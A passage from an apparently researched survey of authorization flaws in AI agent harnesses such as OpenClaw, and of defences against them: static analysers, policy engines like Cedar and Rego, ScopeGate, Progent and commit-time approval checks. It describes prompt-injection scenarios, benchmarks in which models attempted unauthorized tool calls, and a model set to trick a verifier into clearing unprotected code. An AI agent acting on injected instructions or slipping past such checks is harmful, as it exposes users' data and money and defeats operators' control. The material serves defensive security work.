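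Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories about webhook authentication, covering Slack, Discord, Matrix, Twilio, Telnyx and other services. The handler for Telnyx, a phone and messaging provider, did not verify webhooks. The Twilio handler verified them with an exception, the documented option described earlier. GitLab links that exception to compatibility with the free tier of ngrok, a service that makes a program on a local machine reachable from the internet.

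AISLE lists a similar bypass in BlueBubbles, which connects OpenClaw to iMessage. The adapter trusted requests that arrived through a local proxy. A proxy on the same machine can make a request from the internet look local, so the address is poor evidence of who sent it. The fixes that Suwansathit and colleagues examined removed exceptions based on a request's apparent source and verified the signature every time.

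When comparing adapters, the reviewer should look for both the verification code and any conditions that turn it off. An adapter with a correct signature check but a broad exception to it can be as exposed as one with no check.

### The case for a shared identity function

AISLE describes OpenClaw's various allowlists and gates as different implementations of the same check for whether the caller is authorized. Suwansathit and colleagues propose that adapters share one function that determines the sender's identity for every platform, using only a field that the platform assigns and the user can't change. Each platform already documents which fields meet that condition.

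Suwansathit and colleagues propose a second shared interface for webhooks. Each adapter would supply its own verification method, since the platforms differ, but every method would have to pass the same tests. They argue that these tests would have caught the Telnyx, Telegram and Twilio flaws before release. They would also require any new adapter to implement the shared interfaces.

The repairs support the view that the correct design was available from the start. Most removed code, such as the branch that accepted a display name or the early return that skipped a signature. In the Nextcloud Talk adapter, the maintainers also removed "name" from the possible results of a match. Any remaining code that expects a match by name now fails to compile, so developers don't have to find it by reading.

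Later flaws suggest that the identity function would have prevented less than its authors hoped. It would have helped with the 13 flaws they counted, but a function that only reads incoming messages would not correct a list that OpenClaw had filled with the wrong IDs at startup. A shared check also doesn't protect handlers that never call it. In release 2026.2.25, Slack's reaction and pin handlers called one, but the handlers for membership changes and edits in the same adapter did not. On Feishu, the authorization code applied the rules for private messages because another part of the adapter had given it the wrong chat type.

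## Finding missing checks with static analysis

Static analysis uses a program to examine source code without running it. Manual review is slow once a harness has hundreds of handlers, and tests cover only the routes someone thought to test. A static analyser can scan every handler, including the adapter for a chat service the reviewer has never used.

These tools work best on dangerous calls. If a harness builds a shell command from a stranger's message, the analyser can look for the place where the text enters, the function that runs the command and a path between the two. A missing check leaves no such pattern to search for. In the earlier example of two sibling handlers, the one that adds a trusted person has two ordinary lines and lacks a third that would make the check. Many other functions correctly lack that line because they do something harmless or their caller has already made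 the check.

Existing checks can be hard to recognise. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang et al., 2026) lists several forms they take in web applications. A program may compare the caller with an object's owner, query only the caller's records, call a permission function in another file, or attach a rule to the route when it registers the handler. An analyser has to work out which actions need protection, which statements count as checks, and whether a check runs before the action it protects.

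### Comparing entry points in Android

Android's system services are privileged programs that apps call for tasks such as reading the phone's location or changing settings. Each service has entry points, the methods that other programs can call, and developers wrote many of the permission checks inside these methods by hand. No document lists the checks each entry point should have. In *ACMiner*, Gorski, Andow and colleagues (2019) therefore used consistency as a substitute for correctness, assuming that developers are not malicious and get most checks right. Earlier researchers had applied the same idea to the Linux kernel and Android, but the Android tools relied largely on hand-compiled lists of checks.

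ACMiner works in four steps:

1. It finds the entry points of every service and traces which functions each one can call.
2. It looks for code that throws a `SecurityException`, Android's usual way of refusing a request. Any condition on the way to such a refusal is a possible authorization check, so nobody has to list the protected operations in advance.
3. Some entry points refuse a request by returning "false" or empty data instead. To catch these, an expert helps ACMiner build a list of functions that perform checks. The list grew from 33 functions to 875.
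4. It reduces each entry point to the set of checks it contains and compares the sets within each service.

The comparison uses association rule mining, a technique for finding things that usually occur together. A rule X ⇒ Y means that entry points with the checks in X usually have those in Y as well. Its confidence is:

```
entry points with all of X and Y
--------------------------------
   entry points with all of X
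```

ACMiner keeps rules with a confidence of at least 85%. If seven entry points have check X and six of them also have check Y, the rule "X implies Y" has a confidence of 86%. ACMiner then reports the seventh entry point and suggests adding Y.

One flaw it found closely resembles the OpenClaw cases. Two entry points, `hasBaseUserRestriction` and `hasUserRestriction`, give almost the same information about the restrictions on a user's account. The former requires a permission for managing users unless the caller is part of the system, and the latter didn't. (In the paper's illustration, two of three entry points follow the rule, a confidence of only 67%, so the illustration is presumably simplified.)

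Android 7.1.1 had 4,004 entry points, and ACMiner found authorization checks in 1,995 of them. It reported 246 as inconsistent. Gorski and colleagues examined these by hand and identified 28 vulnerabilities, seven of which were both easy to exploit and serious. Google had rated two as moderate severity by the time of publication. About one in nine reported entry points was therefore a real problem, a reasonable rate for a reviewer who would otherwise have had to read thousands.

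Comparing entry points that do different things produced 189 of the 423 rules that didn't point to a vulnerability, more than any other cause. Another 66 arose because entry points made the same check with different arguments. Those differences were false alarms in Android, but in a harness such a difference could be the flaw, if one handler passes `operator.write` to a checking function and a parallel handler passes `operator.admin`.

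Most entry points can also share the wrong check. In Android's location service, nine entry points used a check called `checkOp`, while `getLastLocation` used a form of `noteOp`. ACMiner reported `getLastLocation` as inconsistent. But according to a comment in Android's source, `checkOp` is not a security check and developers should use `noteOp`, so the nine were wrong. The tool still led the researchers to the problem, but they had to read the comment to learn which code to correct.

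ACMiner records that a check exists but not the order of checks or the comparisons they make. It would probably have missed OpenClaw's Signal flaw, where the handler contained the right access check but could queue a reaction before reaching it. ACMiner also stops tracing when one entry point calls another, which is how OpenClaw's `/approve` command reached the approval method. It cannot detect a missing check if every entry point in a service lacks it, because it looks for inconsistencies between entry points.

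### Rules written for an agent harness

ClawAudit, which Zhang and colleagues built alongside their benchmark of OpenClaw advisories, looks for code patterns that have caused flaws before. It adds 47 rules to Semgrep, an existing analyser that compares source code with patterns that look much like code. It also adds 30 queries to CodeQL, another analyser, which turns a program into a database that people can query.

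The researchers organised the rules around five boundaries in a harness, each with a check that the code should make before it continues. For authorization, the code should check whether the caller may invoke the handler. Nine Semgrep rules and four CodeQL queries cover this check, including one for functions that allow access by default. The other boundaries involve areas such as file paths, network requests and the text that goes into prompts.

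Many of the rules look for a risky operation in a function that doesn't contain a suitable guard. For example, one query finds code that builds a file path from a variable with a name like `input` or `filename`, then looks for a call in the same function that keeps the path inside a permitted folder. CodeQL can check every call in the function, while the Semgrep rules only detect guards in particular positions around the operation.

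#### The test on past advisories

Zhang and colleagues began with all 602 advisories that OpenClaw published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. For each one, they looked for the commit that fixed the flaw and downloaded the files it changed, as they stood just before the fix. They were left with 446 advisories after excluding those with no recoverable fix or no JavaScript or TypeScript to scan. (The paper's appendix counts only 365 advisories with a link to a commit, which is hard to reconcile with 446.)

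They wrote the rules using the 229 advisories published before 1 April. After finishing the rules, they collected the other 217 as a held-out set and tested the rules on it once. This guards against rules that only match names in old code. The table gives recall, the share of known flaws that a tool detects.

| Configuration | Advisories used to write the rules (229) | Held-out advisories (217) |
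|---|---|---|
| Semgrep alone | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL alone | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

Recall on the held-out set was within four percentage points of recall on the older set in every configuration, so the rules did not depend on details of the advisories they were based on. The standard rules did badly even though Semgrep had about 2,815 of them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the standard rules' focus on conventional web applications, which don't load skills or assemble prompts.

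The results for authorization flaws, across all 446 advisories, varied by weakness class:

| Weakness class | Advisories | Semgrep alone | Semgrep with ClawAudit | CodeQL alone | CodeQL with ClawAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-863, incorrect authorization | 77 | 23.4% | 58.4% | 9.1% | 80.5% |
| CWE-285, improper authorization | 18 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% | 83.3% |
| CWE-862, missing authorization | 10 | 10.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 40.0% |
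| CWE-269, improper privilege management | 9 | 11.1% | 44.4% | 0% | 66.7% |

On the held-out advisories alone, CodeQL with ClawAudit detected 81% of the 37 in CWE-863 and 86% of the seven in CWE-285. Semgrep with ClawAudit detected 70% and 71%, respectively. The weakest CodeQL result in the table is for CWE-862, the class that most directly describes a missing check, though its ten advisories are too few for a firm conclusion.

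#### What counted as a detection

Zhang and colleagues report a recall of more than 80% for both CWE-863 and CWE-285, which seems to conflict with their own discussion a few pages later. There they write that rules struggle with both classes, because whether such code is correct depends on the intended policy and the flawed version can look exactly like correct code.

The explanation is mostly that the researchers counted an advisory as detected if any rule reported anything in a file that the fix had changed. Suppose a handler in such a file has no scope check, and a ClawAudit rule reports that another function in the file parses data without limiting its size. The missing scope check would count as detected, although the report is about a different problem.

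The researchers reasonably chose not to require a match on the exact lines, since fixes often restructure a function or move a check into a helper, and a stricter rule would have missed some genuine detections. They acknowledge that their method can also count unrelated findings. Only four CodeQL queries covered authentication and authorization, so some of the CWE-863 detections probably came from rules about other things.

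The rules can have high recall even though they can't determine which permission a handler should require. They often lead a reviewer to a file that needed repair, and where a project uses a named function for authorization, a rule may correctly flag a handler that doesn't call it. But no pattern could establish that `/allowlist` should require `operator.admin`. That handler already checked whether the sender could use commands, so a rule that flags only handlers with no checks might well have missed it.

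A better test would run the same rules on the repaired files. If a rule still reports a file after the missing check is added, it probably wasn't detecting the missing check. The benchmark doesn't include this comparison, so the recall figures are best read as measuring how well ClawAudit chooses files for a person to inspect.

#### Findings in current code

The researchers also ran ClawAudit on the whole OpenClaw repository as it stood on 5 June 2026. Excluding test files, the Semgrep rules produced 3,473 findings and the CodeQL queries 3,756. One reviewer examined 25 findings from each set and judged three in each correct, a precision of 12%. A finding counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule describes, whether or not the code was exploitable.

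Two causes of false alarms appear in this small sample of fifty findings. Many rules treat a variable as attacker-controlled because of its name, but in OpenClaw, variables with those names often hold trusted settings. The rules also miss guards that developers have moved into other functions. The broad rules that fired most often produced no correct findings. Each of the six correct findings came from a different, narrowly written rule. One of these rules was the CodeQL query for authorization functions that allow access by default.

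OpenClaw is also the only harness in the evaluation. Zhang and colleagues expect many of the rules to work on similar agents but leave testing this to future work. To address the policy problem, they suggest inferring a project's policy from its permission helpers, route definitions and past fixes, then checking each handler against it. This would combine the knowledge of harnesses built into ClawAudit with the kind of comparison used in ACMiner.

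### Making a model prove that a check exists

Language models can recognise a permission check in code they have never seen, which is hard to do with rules. They can also mistake a statement that restricts nothing for a check. FLINT, a system Yang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses a model to find possible checks and a conventional program to decide whether they work.

FLINT checks web applications for flaws in object-level authorization, which determines whether a caller may perform an operation on a particular stored object, such as one user's document. The model first identifies the functions that handle requests. For each one, FLINT gathers the relevant code, including the functions it calls, and the model fills in a form called a certificate. The certificate lists every object the request can select, every access to those objects, and every statement that supposedly restricts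 the caller. Each entry must quote a line of code exactly.

FLINT accepts the model's list of accesses without verifying it, because an invented access can only cause a false alarm. It accepts a claimed check only after a symbolic verifier, which follows fixed rules and uses no model, confirms it in the code. A model's mistake about a check can therefore waste a reviewer's time, but in principle it can't cause FLINT to treat an unprotected access as safe.

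#### How the verifier decides

The verifier traces each value in a claimed check to its source, which may be the authenticated caller, the request, a stored record or a constant. An ownership check, for example, must compare the authenticated caller with the owner of the object that the handler is about to use. A failed check must also stop the request or exclude the object from the results.

FLINT then calculates how much authority the caller has over the object at each point in the code. It uses four levels:

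```
NONE < READ < WRITE < FULL
```

Reading an object requires READ, and writing, deleting or creating one requires WRITE. No operation requires FULL, the level a caller gets from a verified comparison with the object's owner.

A hypothetical handler deletes a saved conversation after checking only that the caller may view it. The check gives the caller READ, but deletion needs WRITE, so FLINT reports the access. If the handler instead compares the caller with the conversation's owner, the caller has FULL and the deletion passes. If another branch skips the comparison, FLINT takes the lower level where the branches meet and reports the deletion again. The order of statements also matters, because FLINT doesn't count a check that comes after the deletion.

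FLINT's check resembles the privilege-ordering check, but it compares each operation with a fixed requirement rather than with another handler. Its levels are also much coarser than OpenClaw's scopes, since editing a greeting and editing a list of administrators would both need WRITE.

When the verifier can't clear an access, it fetches any missing code and sends the model a description of the problem. The model can then generate new claims, which must also be verified. Some accesses remain undecided because they depend on a function whose meaning can't be determined from the code, and FLINT reports these separately as leads.

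In a later step, FLINT compares sibling handlers directly. It records which verified checks protect each type of object across the application. If at least two other handlers have a strictly stronger check than the handler under review, FLINT prompts the model to identify the access that the stronger check should protect. This step can add findings but not remove them. It found a flaw in a plugin for Mattermost, the workplace chat service. The handlers for deleting and editing a comment checked that the caller owned it, but the handler for restoring a deleted comment did not. Mattermost has confirmed the report.

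#### What FLINT found

Yang and colleagues ran FLINT on 57 popular open-source applications and found 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 44 of them. They confirmed each vulnerability on their own installation, using accounts with the lowest suitable privileges, and reported them all to the developers.

In 40 of the 112 flaws, the handler had no check. In 41 it checked the wrong object, and in five the check required too low a permission level. Searching only for handlers without a check would therefore miss most of these flaws. Comparing siblings accounted for only one of the 112, the Mattermost flaw. This doesn't show that such mismatches are rare, because FLINT uses the comparison only as a supplement and requires two siblings with a stronger check.

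For a controlled test, the researchers collected 69 pairs of handlers from 35 repositories. Each pair contains a handler before and after a public security fix. A useful tool should report only the flawed version. The percentages below are averages across the repositories.

| Tool | Flawed versions reported | Repaired versions reported | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT, all definite findings | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
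| FLINT, top category only | 47.9% | 4.5% | 46.2% |
| The same model, shown the same code | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Claude Code | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
| Codex CLI | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |
| Semgrep | 17.1% | 16.2% | 1.0% |

The researchers emphasise the comparison between 85.2% with the certificate and verifier and 46.7% with the model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, alone. The full report also raised more false alarms on repaired code, but its top category matched the model's recall with fewer than half as many false alarms.

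The coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, did better than FLINT on all three measures. They used the same DeepSeek model but could search the whole repository. Claude Code took four to five times as long per handler and cost four to five times as much, though the total for a single harness is still small. The Semgrep row illustrates the concern about ClawAudit's recall, because Semgrep reported flawed and repaired versions almost equally often and told hardly any pairs apart.

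The agents also did better in a test that is especially relevant to sibling handlers. The researchers weakened real fixes so that the original flaw returned, usually by replacing the required permission with a lesser one. Of 31 weakened fixes, FLINT reported 24, Claude Code 27 and Codex CLI 30. These differences could be due to chance, but Yang and colleagues note that the agents were better at spotting a weaker permission when the application has finer-grained permissions than read and write, as OpenClaw does.

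FLINT's clearances have stronger evidence behind them. In one experiment, the researchers gave it 2,926 false claims about real code, and none led it to clear an access known to be unprotected. They also told a model to get each access accepted by any means it could. On its first attempt, the model got three of 34 known vulnerabilities cleared. The researchers added rules to close those gaps and repeated the exercise, but they were still finding occasional gaps near the end, including one in a version they had considered final.

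The test also somewhat overstates FLINT's performance. Its developers improved it while running it on these same sets of code, so the 85.2% is not a held-out result like ClawAudit's. When they asked the model for a second set of certificates, FLINT again reported 61 flawed versions, but it reported 34 repaired versions, up from 21. With a larger DeepSeek model, the share of pairs FLINT told apart fell to 29.6%, possibly because the developers had written the prompts for the smaller model.

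#### Whether the results apply to a harness

The paper's selective list of results includes Gitea (code hosting), Grafana (monitoring dashboards) and Strapi (website content management), but no agent platforms. Although FLINT can parse TypeScript, OpenClaw's main language, nobody appears to have published a test of it on an agent harness.

A more basic mismatch is that FLINT concentrates on objects that a request selects, such as a record with a particular number, while many OpenClaw flaws concern what role a caller needs to use a command at all. FLINT treats a check on the caller's role as a gate that covers no particular object. An `operator.admin` check is the right protection for a configuration command, but FLINT's main analysis isn't designed to verify that kind of check. FLINT separately reports routes that are open to the wrong role, but the results above don't measure how well it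 finds them.

Its guarantee also depends on several assumptions. Three of them are particularly important in a harness:

- The value that the code treats as the caller really is the authenticated caller. In the OpenClaw plugin flaw described earlier, an internal client with administrator scopes took the caller's place, so a verifier could have approved a check on the wrong identity.
- A permission function decides what its name suggests. FLINT can't tell whether a function called `canManage` applies the policy that the owner intended.
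- Checks attached to a route run before its handler. OpenClaw's gates on chat commands depended partly on how a message arrived, and a flaw in that logic let some requests through.

The other two assumptions are that FLINT matches each call with the right function, and that a verified restriction on a database query, or a link between two objects, grants the level the model assigned to it. FLINT also can't check an access that the model leaves out of the certificate. In five complete applications, 10 of the 335 handlers FLINT cleared called code it had not examined and might have contained such an access.

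### Checking how an agent is assembled

Some static analyzers examine how an agent's steps and tools are connected instead of the permission logic in its handlers. They suit programs built with frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI, where developers declare in code which step can follow which.

*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) converts such a program into a graph and can check whether every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human approval step. It removes all the human steps from the graph and tests whether the tool is still reachable from the start. If it is, the remaining path bypasses approval, and Agentproof can show it to the developer. The check applies complete mediation to a workflow and covers paths that no test has exercised.

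Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 example workflows, some with deliberate defects, and found that 10 had no human step anywhere. They considered several of these findings debatable, since a low-risk workflow may not need one. They don't report how often a workflow had an approval step but also a path around it, which is harder to detect and matters most for inconsistent authorization.

The check depends on recognising human steps correctly. In LangGraph programs, Agentproof currently looks for "human" in the step's name, so it would treat a step called `manager_approval` as an ordinary model call. The check also depends on the framework enforcing what the graph shows. Google's ADK had a confirmation step but didn't verify that the tool received the approved arguments, and a graph would not have revealed that.

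AgentFlow builds a more detailed graph that also includes prompts, memory and approval policies. In *AGENTFLOW*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) applied it to 5,399 agent programs from GitHub and found 238 in which text from a prompt could influence the arguments of a sensitive tool. As written, the published query would also match paths that an approval protects, so 238 is not a count of missing checks. Because the graph records approvals, a reviewer could presumably search it for sensitive tools without one, but the researchers didn't test that. They also exclude finished products such as OpenClaw from AgentFlow's scope.

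Agent Audit (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) is closer to an ordinary security scanner. It has 57 rules for Python agent code and for the configuration files that connect agents to MCP servers, covering problems such as excessive access to files, missing authentication and passwords left in the code. In the researchers' own benchmark of 22 samples, it found 40 of 42 flaws and raised six false alarms, while Semgrep found 10 flaws. Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, and it only searches TypeScript and JavaScript for text patterns. It could be useful for checking the configuration around a harness, but it isn't designed to compare the permissions of two handlers.

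### What each method asks of a reviewer

The methods differ in whether the reviewer does most of the work before the scan or after it.

ACMiner needs extensive preparation. Gorski and colleagues spent about 48 hours identifying functions that perform checks and up to 10 more turning the list into reusable patterns. They then spent roughly 56 hours studying the conditions that ACMiner had collected and 16 more writing a filter for the irrelevant ones. Most of that work carries over to later versions of Android, but not to a harness with different conventions. To adapt the method, a reviewer would first have to find out how the harness refuses requests, since one handler might throw an exception and another might return a chat message. After the scan, someone still has to decide whether each pair of entry points does comparable work.

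ClawAudit's rules are public and ready to run on OpenClaw, but they produce thousands of findings. The researchers recommend prioritising the narrow rules and combining the broad ones with further analysis. To audit another harness, a reviewer would probably also have to replace the names of the functions that the rules recognise as guards.

FLINT costs little to run, at about $0.006 for each handler's certificate, but its long reports take work to review. In the five complete applications, 49% of the 786 handlers had at least one definite finding. FLINT sorts its findings into categories and puts those where the model described an attack at the top. The researchers read all 24 findings in that category and judged eight real or plausible, seven minor and nine mistaken. A reviewer should also confirm the assumptions behind a clearance, especially which value identifies the caller and what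 each permission function actually allows.

A coding agent needs the least preparation, because the researchers only had to give it the repository and ask about one handler. But its answer is a model's judgement, so the reviewer has to confirm both the flaws it reports and the checks it labels sufficient.

Agentproof and AgentFlow require a program built with a framework they support. For Agentproof's path check, the reviewer must also list the sensitive tools and make sure that the graph labels human steps correctly. Agent Audit runs with a single command and no special configuration, and the reviewer mainly has to remember that it covers little of the authorization logic. The source analysis in guardscope requires judging whether a control is in a position to intercept an action at all.

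If a project has never stated how much privilege an action should require, these tools can only infer it from the majority of handlers, past repairs or a model's reading of function names, and each of those can be wrong. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) argue that checking agents before deployment has to begin with explicit specifications, such as a rule that a subagent may never hold a capability that its parent lacked when it started the subagent. With such a rule in writing, an analyser can compare the code with what the project intended, and a reviewer no longer has to guess from the neighbouring handlers.

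## Writing permissions as code and enforcing them in one place

Once a project has written down how much privilege each action requires, its harness can enforce those rules directly. This is usually called policy-as-code. The permission rules go in separate files, in a language that a program can evaluate. For each request, a policy decision point evaluates the rules and returns an answer. A policy enforcement point in front of the action then allows or blocks it.

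Under policy-as-code, the handlers no longer contain permission logic. In the earlier example, the handler that adds a trusted person lacked a permission check that its sibling had. With this design, neither handler contains the check, because the code that dispatches commands gets an authorization decision before it calls either one.

### Rego and Cedar

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine for such decisions, with a rule language called Rego. A program sends OPA a structured description of a request and gets back a decision, which the program must then apply itself. One Rego rule can cover both commands in the example:

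```
package harness

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action in {"set_greeting", "add_trusted_person"}
    "admin" in input.caller.scopes
}
```

Both conditions inside the braces must hold for OPA to allow the request. To let ordinary users add trusted people, a developer would have to edit this rule or write another `allow` rule, and a reviewer would see that change next to the rule for greetings.

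The `default` line is easy to leave out. Without it, OPA returns "undefined" rather than `false` when no rule applies, and a harness that refuses only on an explicit `false` would let the request through.

AWS developed Cedar specifically for authorization. Each Cedar policy permits or forbids a principal (the caller) to perform an action on a resource, sometimes under further conditions. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets a user named John process refunds of less than $500. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) reports that the engine allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies and no forbid policy does.

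Cedar ignores a policy that fails with an error, for instance because someone misspelt an attribute. This is safe for a permit policy, but ignoring a broken forbid policy could let through a request that the policy's author meant to block. Cedar's validator catches such errors in advance if the project supplies a schema of its callers, actions and resources.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification supplements a policy language such as Rego by defining where in an agent's loop the harness should request a decision, what information it should send, and what it should do if the policy engine fails. Rego and Cedar don't define these themselves. Microsoft also has a toolkit in public preview that evaluates each tool call against rules in YAML, Rego or Cedar. In Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS attaches Cedar policies to a gateway, which then blocks every tool call that no policy permits.

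### What agent frameworks check by default

Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit examined agent frameworks without such an engine. All three projects limited which tools an agent could call (capability gating), but none authorized each call by default.

LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model gave, check the format of the arguments and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value doesn't reliably stop the call, and human approval is optional. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but doesn't treat the attempt as a security event. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed list of permitted actions and relies on an API key with limited permissions. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplied.

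The audit covered public source code at fixed versions. It didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may have further checks. Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report these defaults as vulnerabilities.

Developers who build on these frameworks can't safely leave authorization to the model. In a companion benchmark, Mellafe Zuvic presented an attacker's instruction as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models attempted the unauthorized call in 60% of trials on average, and fifteen flagship models in 19%.

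Many projects nevertheless write their restrictions as text for the model to read. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study of ag
 instruction files in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the harness. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* places systems that rely on the agent's own reasoning for authorization at the lowest of five maturity levels, and Cedar policies that deny by default at the fourth.

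### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic built ScopeGate to make the missing decision. It runs between the model and the tools, uses no language model and checks each call in five stages:

1. Scope: the tool must appear in the operator's policy.
2. Argument values: if the policy lists permitted values for an argument, such as verified payout accounts, the model's value must be on the list.
3. Money ceiling: an amount must be a finite number between zero and the operator's limit.
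4. Idempotency: where the policy requires it, the harness must supply an idempotency key, a unique label that lets a service recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, paying twice.
5. Default deny: ScopeGate allows only calls that pass every stage, and it treats any error as a refusal.

The operator's policy must not depend on anything the model has produced. Otherwise, the text that led the model to name an attacker's account could also put that account on the verified list.

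ScopeGate refused the payout change that LangChain had carried out. It also refused all 48 calls that Mellafe Zuvic designed to get around it. In a further test, a model tried for 40 rounds to get past ScopeGate and was given the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 of the model's unauthorized calls. It refused none of ten legitimate calls.

The 48 designed calls had exposed a fault in an earlier prototype, which failed open when the amount was NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for undefined results. The prototype rejected only amounts greater than the limit, so NaN passed because it isn't greater than any number. The repaired check rejects NaN because it requires a finite number within the permitted range.

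One person wrote the control, the attacks and the benchmark, and the samples are small. Mellafe Zuvic acknowledges that the perfect scores apply only to these attacks and don't prove that a bypass is impossible.

The published procedure also has gaps that matter for a harness like OpenClaw. It checks an argument only if the operator has listed values for it or set a limit on it, and it never checks the caller's role. Callers with `operator.write` and `operator.admin` would get the same authorization decisions unless the operator loaded a different policy for each scope.

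### How a solver detects wider permissions

A fixed policy may suit a payment agent with a few known accounts, but a personal assistant's tasks vary too much for an operator to write rules for each one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the policy from the user's request and update it as the agent works. ScopeGate forbids this, while Progent relies on a conventional program to check every update for new permissions.

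A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. Forbid rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

Suppose a user asks the agent to work through a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. One task is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to the policy for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. If one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model might then propose allowing the agent to send email.

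Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing of P if:

```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

Any other change is an expansion. In the example, limiting the Slack recipient narrows the policy, while adding the Slack tool and adding permission to send email are both expansions. A change that drops ten permissions and adds one is also an expansion, even though it makes the policy shorter.

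Progent can't list every possible call, so it converts both policies into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values make a formula true. For each tool, the solver looks for arguments that P′ would allow and P would block. Progent applies the update automatically if there are none, and otherwise the update needs approval. ConLeash's ordering of tool calls, described earlier, supports a similar comparison between a call and a previous approval.

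Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks in which agents encounter hostile instructions. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, and from 70.3% for an undefended agent to 3.9% on ASB. The agents lost little useful work on either benchmark. However, the researchers approved every expansion automatically in these tests, to represent a careless user. The figures therefore show how well the model wrote the policies, but are weak evidence of the solver's contribution. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload would probably be manageable.

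A user may still approve an expansion that the task doesn't need. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task requires.

### What analysis can prove about a policy

The same kind of analysis can help people who edit policies by hand. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that compares a new set of Cedar policies with the old one and classifies the new set as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each set allows something the other doesn't).

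In AWS's example, a developer splits one rule for a photo-sharing app into three: owners may view their own photos, anyone may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The tool reports that the new rules are less permissive than the original, because the last one also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. The difference is easy to miss, and an ordinary test would reveal it only if someone had thought to try that case, whereas the solver checks every possible request.

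A solver could probably also run the privilege-ordering check by searching for a caller who may add a trusted person but may not change the greeting. AWS's tool doesn't include this comparison, but AWS has published the underlying compiler for others to build on.

None of this shows that the rules are what the project intended. *AutoCedar* (2026) tested how accurately a language model turns written requirements into Cedar policies. The model's policy was equivalent to an independent reference in 178 of 200 cases when a verifier checked its drafts, and in 132 without the verifier. A person or model has to approve the statements that the verifier checks against, so a mistake in them could pass every later test.

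Policy analysis also can't find code that bypasses the policy check. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cedar-based control between an agent's tools and the systems behind them. The paper proves that an agent's own policy can't exceed the limits set by the data's owner. The proof assumes that every relevant call passes through the control, and that a component called a connector translates the whole call into terms the policy covers. The policy doesn't apply to any field or function the connector leaves out.

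OpenClaw's February 2026 table of methods and scopes had a similar limitation, because an agent run could still reach owner-only tools. Progent's proxy needs no changes to the agent, and it covers tools the agent reaches through MCP but not the agent's built-in tools. A policy solver would also miss the routes that guardscope found outside most controls, so a project still needs the inventory of routes.

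### Approvals that do not cover what runs

A harness can ask for permission and then do something the approval didn't cover. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 fixed advisories of this kind, 13 for OpenClaw and two each for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the content of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the approval didn't cover what the product executed, often because the harness had displayed or recorded only part of it.

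| Product | What someone approved | What ran | What the fix checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A script | The script after its content had changed | The script still matches the approved copy |
| OpenClaw | A queued action on a node | The action after the owner had tightened the policy | The policy in force at delivery |
| Cursor | An MCP server's settings | A command that someone had edited later | A changed entry gets a new approval |
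| OpenClaw | A run on one node | The run on another node | Both steps name the same node |
| OpenClaw | The command on display | Arguments that the display left out | The display includes every argument |
| OpenClaw | A command in one folder | The command in another folder | The approval applies only to that folder |
| Claude Code | A plugin at a fixed version | A branch with the same name | The downloaded version matches the approved one |

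The first three cases in the table involved a change after approval. Vendors assigned CWE-367, the class for facts that change between being checked and being used, to four of the five advisories of this kind and to none of the other 12. A reviewer who searched for CWE-367 would therefore miss 13 of the 17 advisories.

Santos-Grueiro set the selection rules before reading the advisories and left out four doubtful cases, but the sample, which comes mostly from one heavily studied product, doesn't show how common either kind is.

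#### Checking at the moment of the effect

The proposed remedy is commit-time authorization. The service that makes an effect permanent must check, at that moment, that one complete justification supports it:

- an approval for this exact effect is still in force
- the facts on which the approval depended are still true
- any steps that had to come first are complete
- the request about to run matches the approved one
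- nobody has cancelled or replaced this run

All of these must belong to the same approval. Suppose one person approves a change to version 7 of a support ticket, and someone else then edits the ticket, creating version 8. A second person approves the change for version 8 and then withdraws that approval. If the service checks separately whether any approval is in force and whether any approval names the current version, the first approval passes one check and the withdrawn approval passes the other. But nobody currently approves the change to version 8. This mistake appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 advisories.

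The check and the action it authorizes also have to happen as one indivisible step, such as a single database transaction. In one test, a service that checked the approval and the ticket shortly before writing caught approvals already withdrawn but missed those withdrawn between the check and the write.

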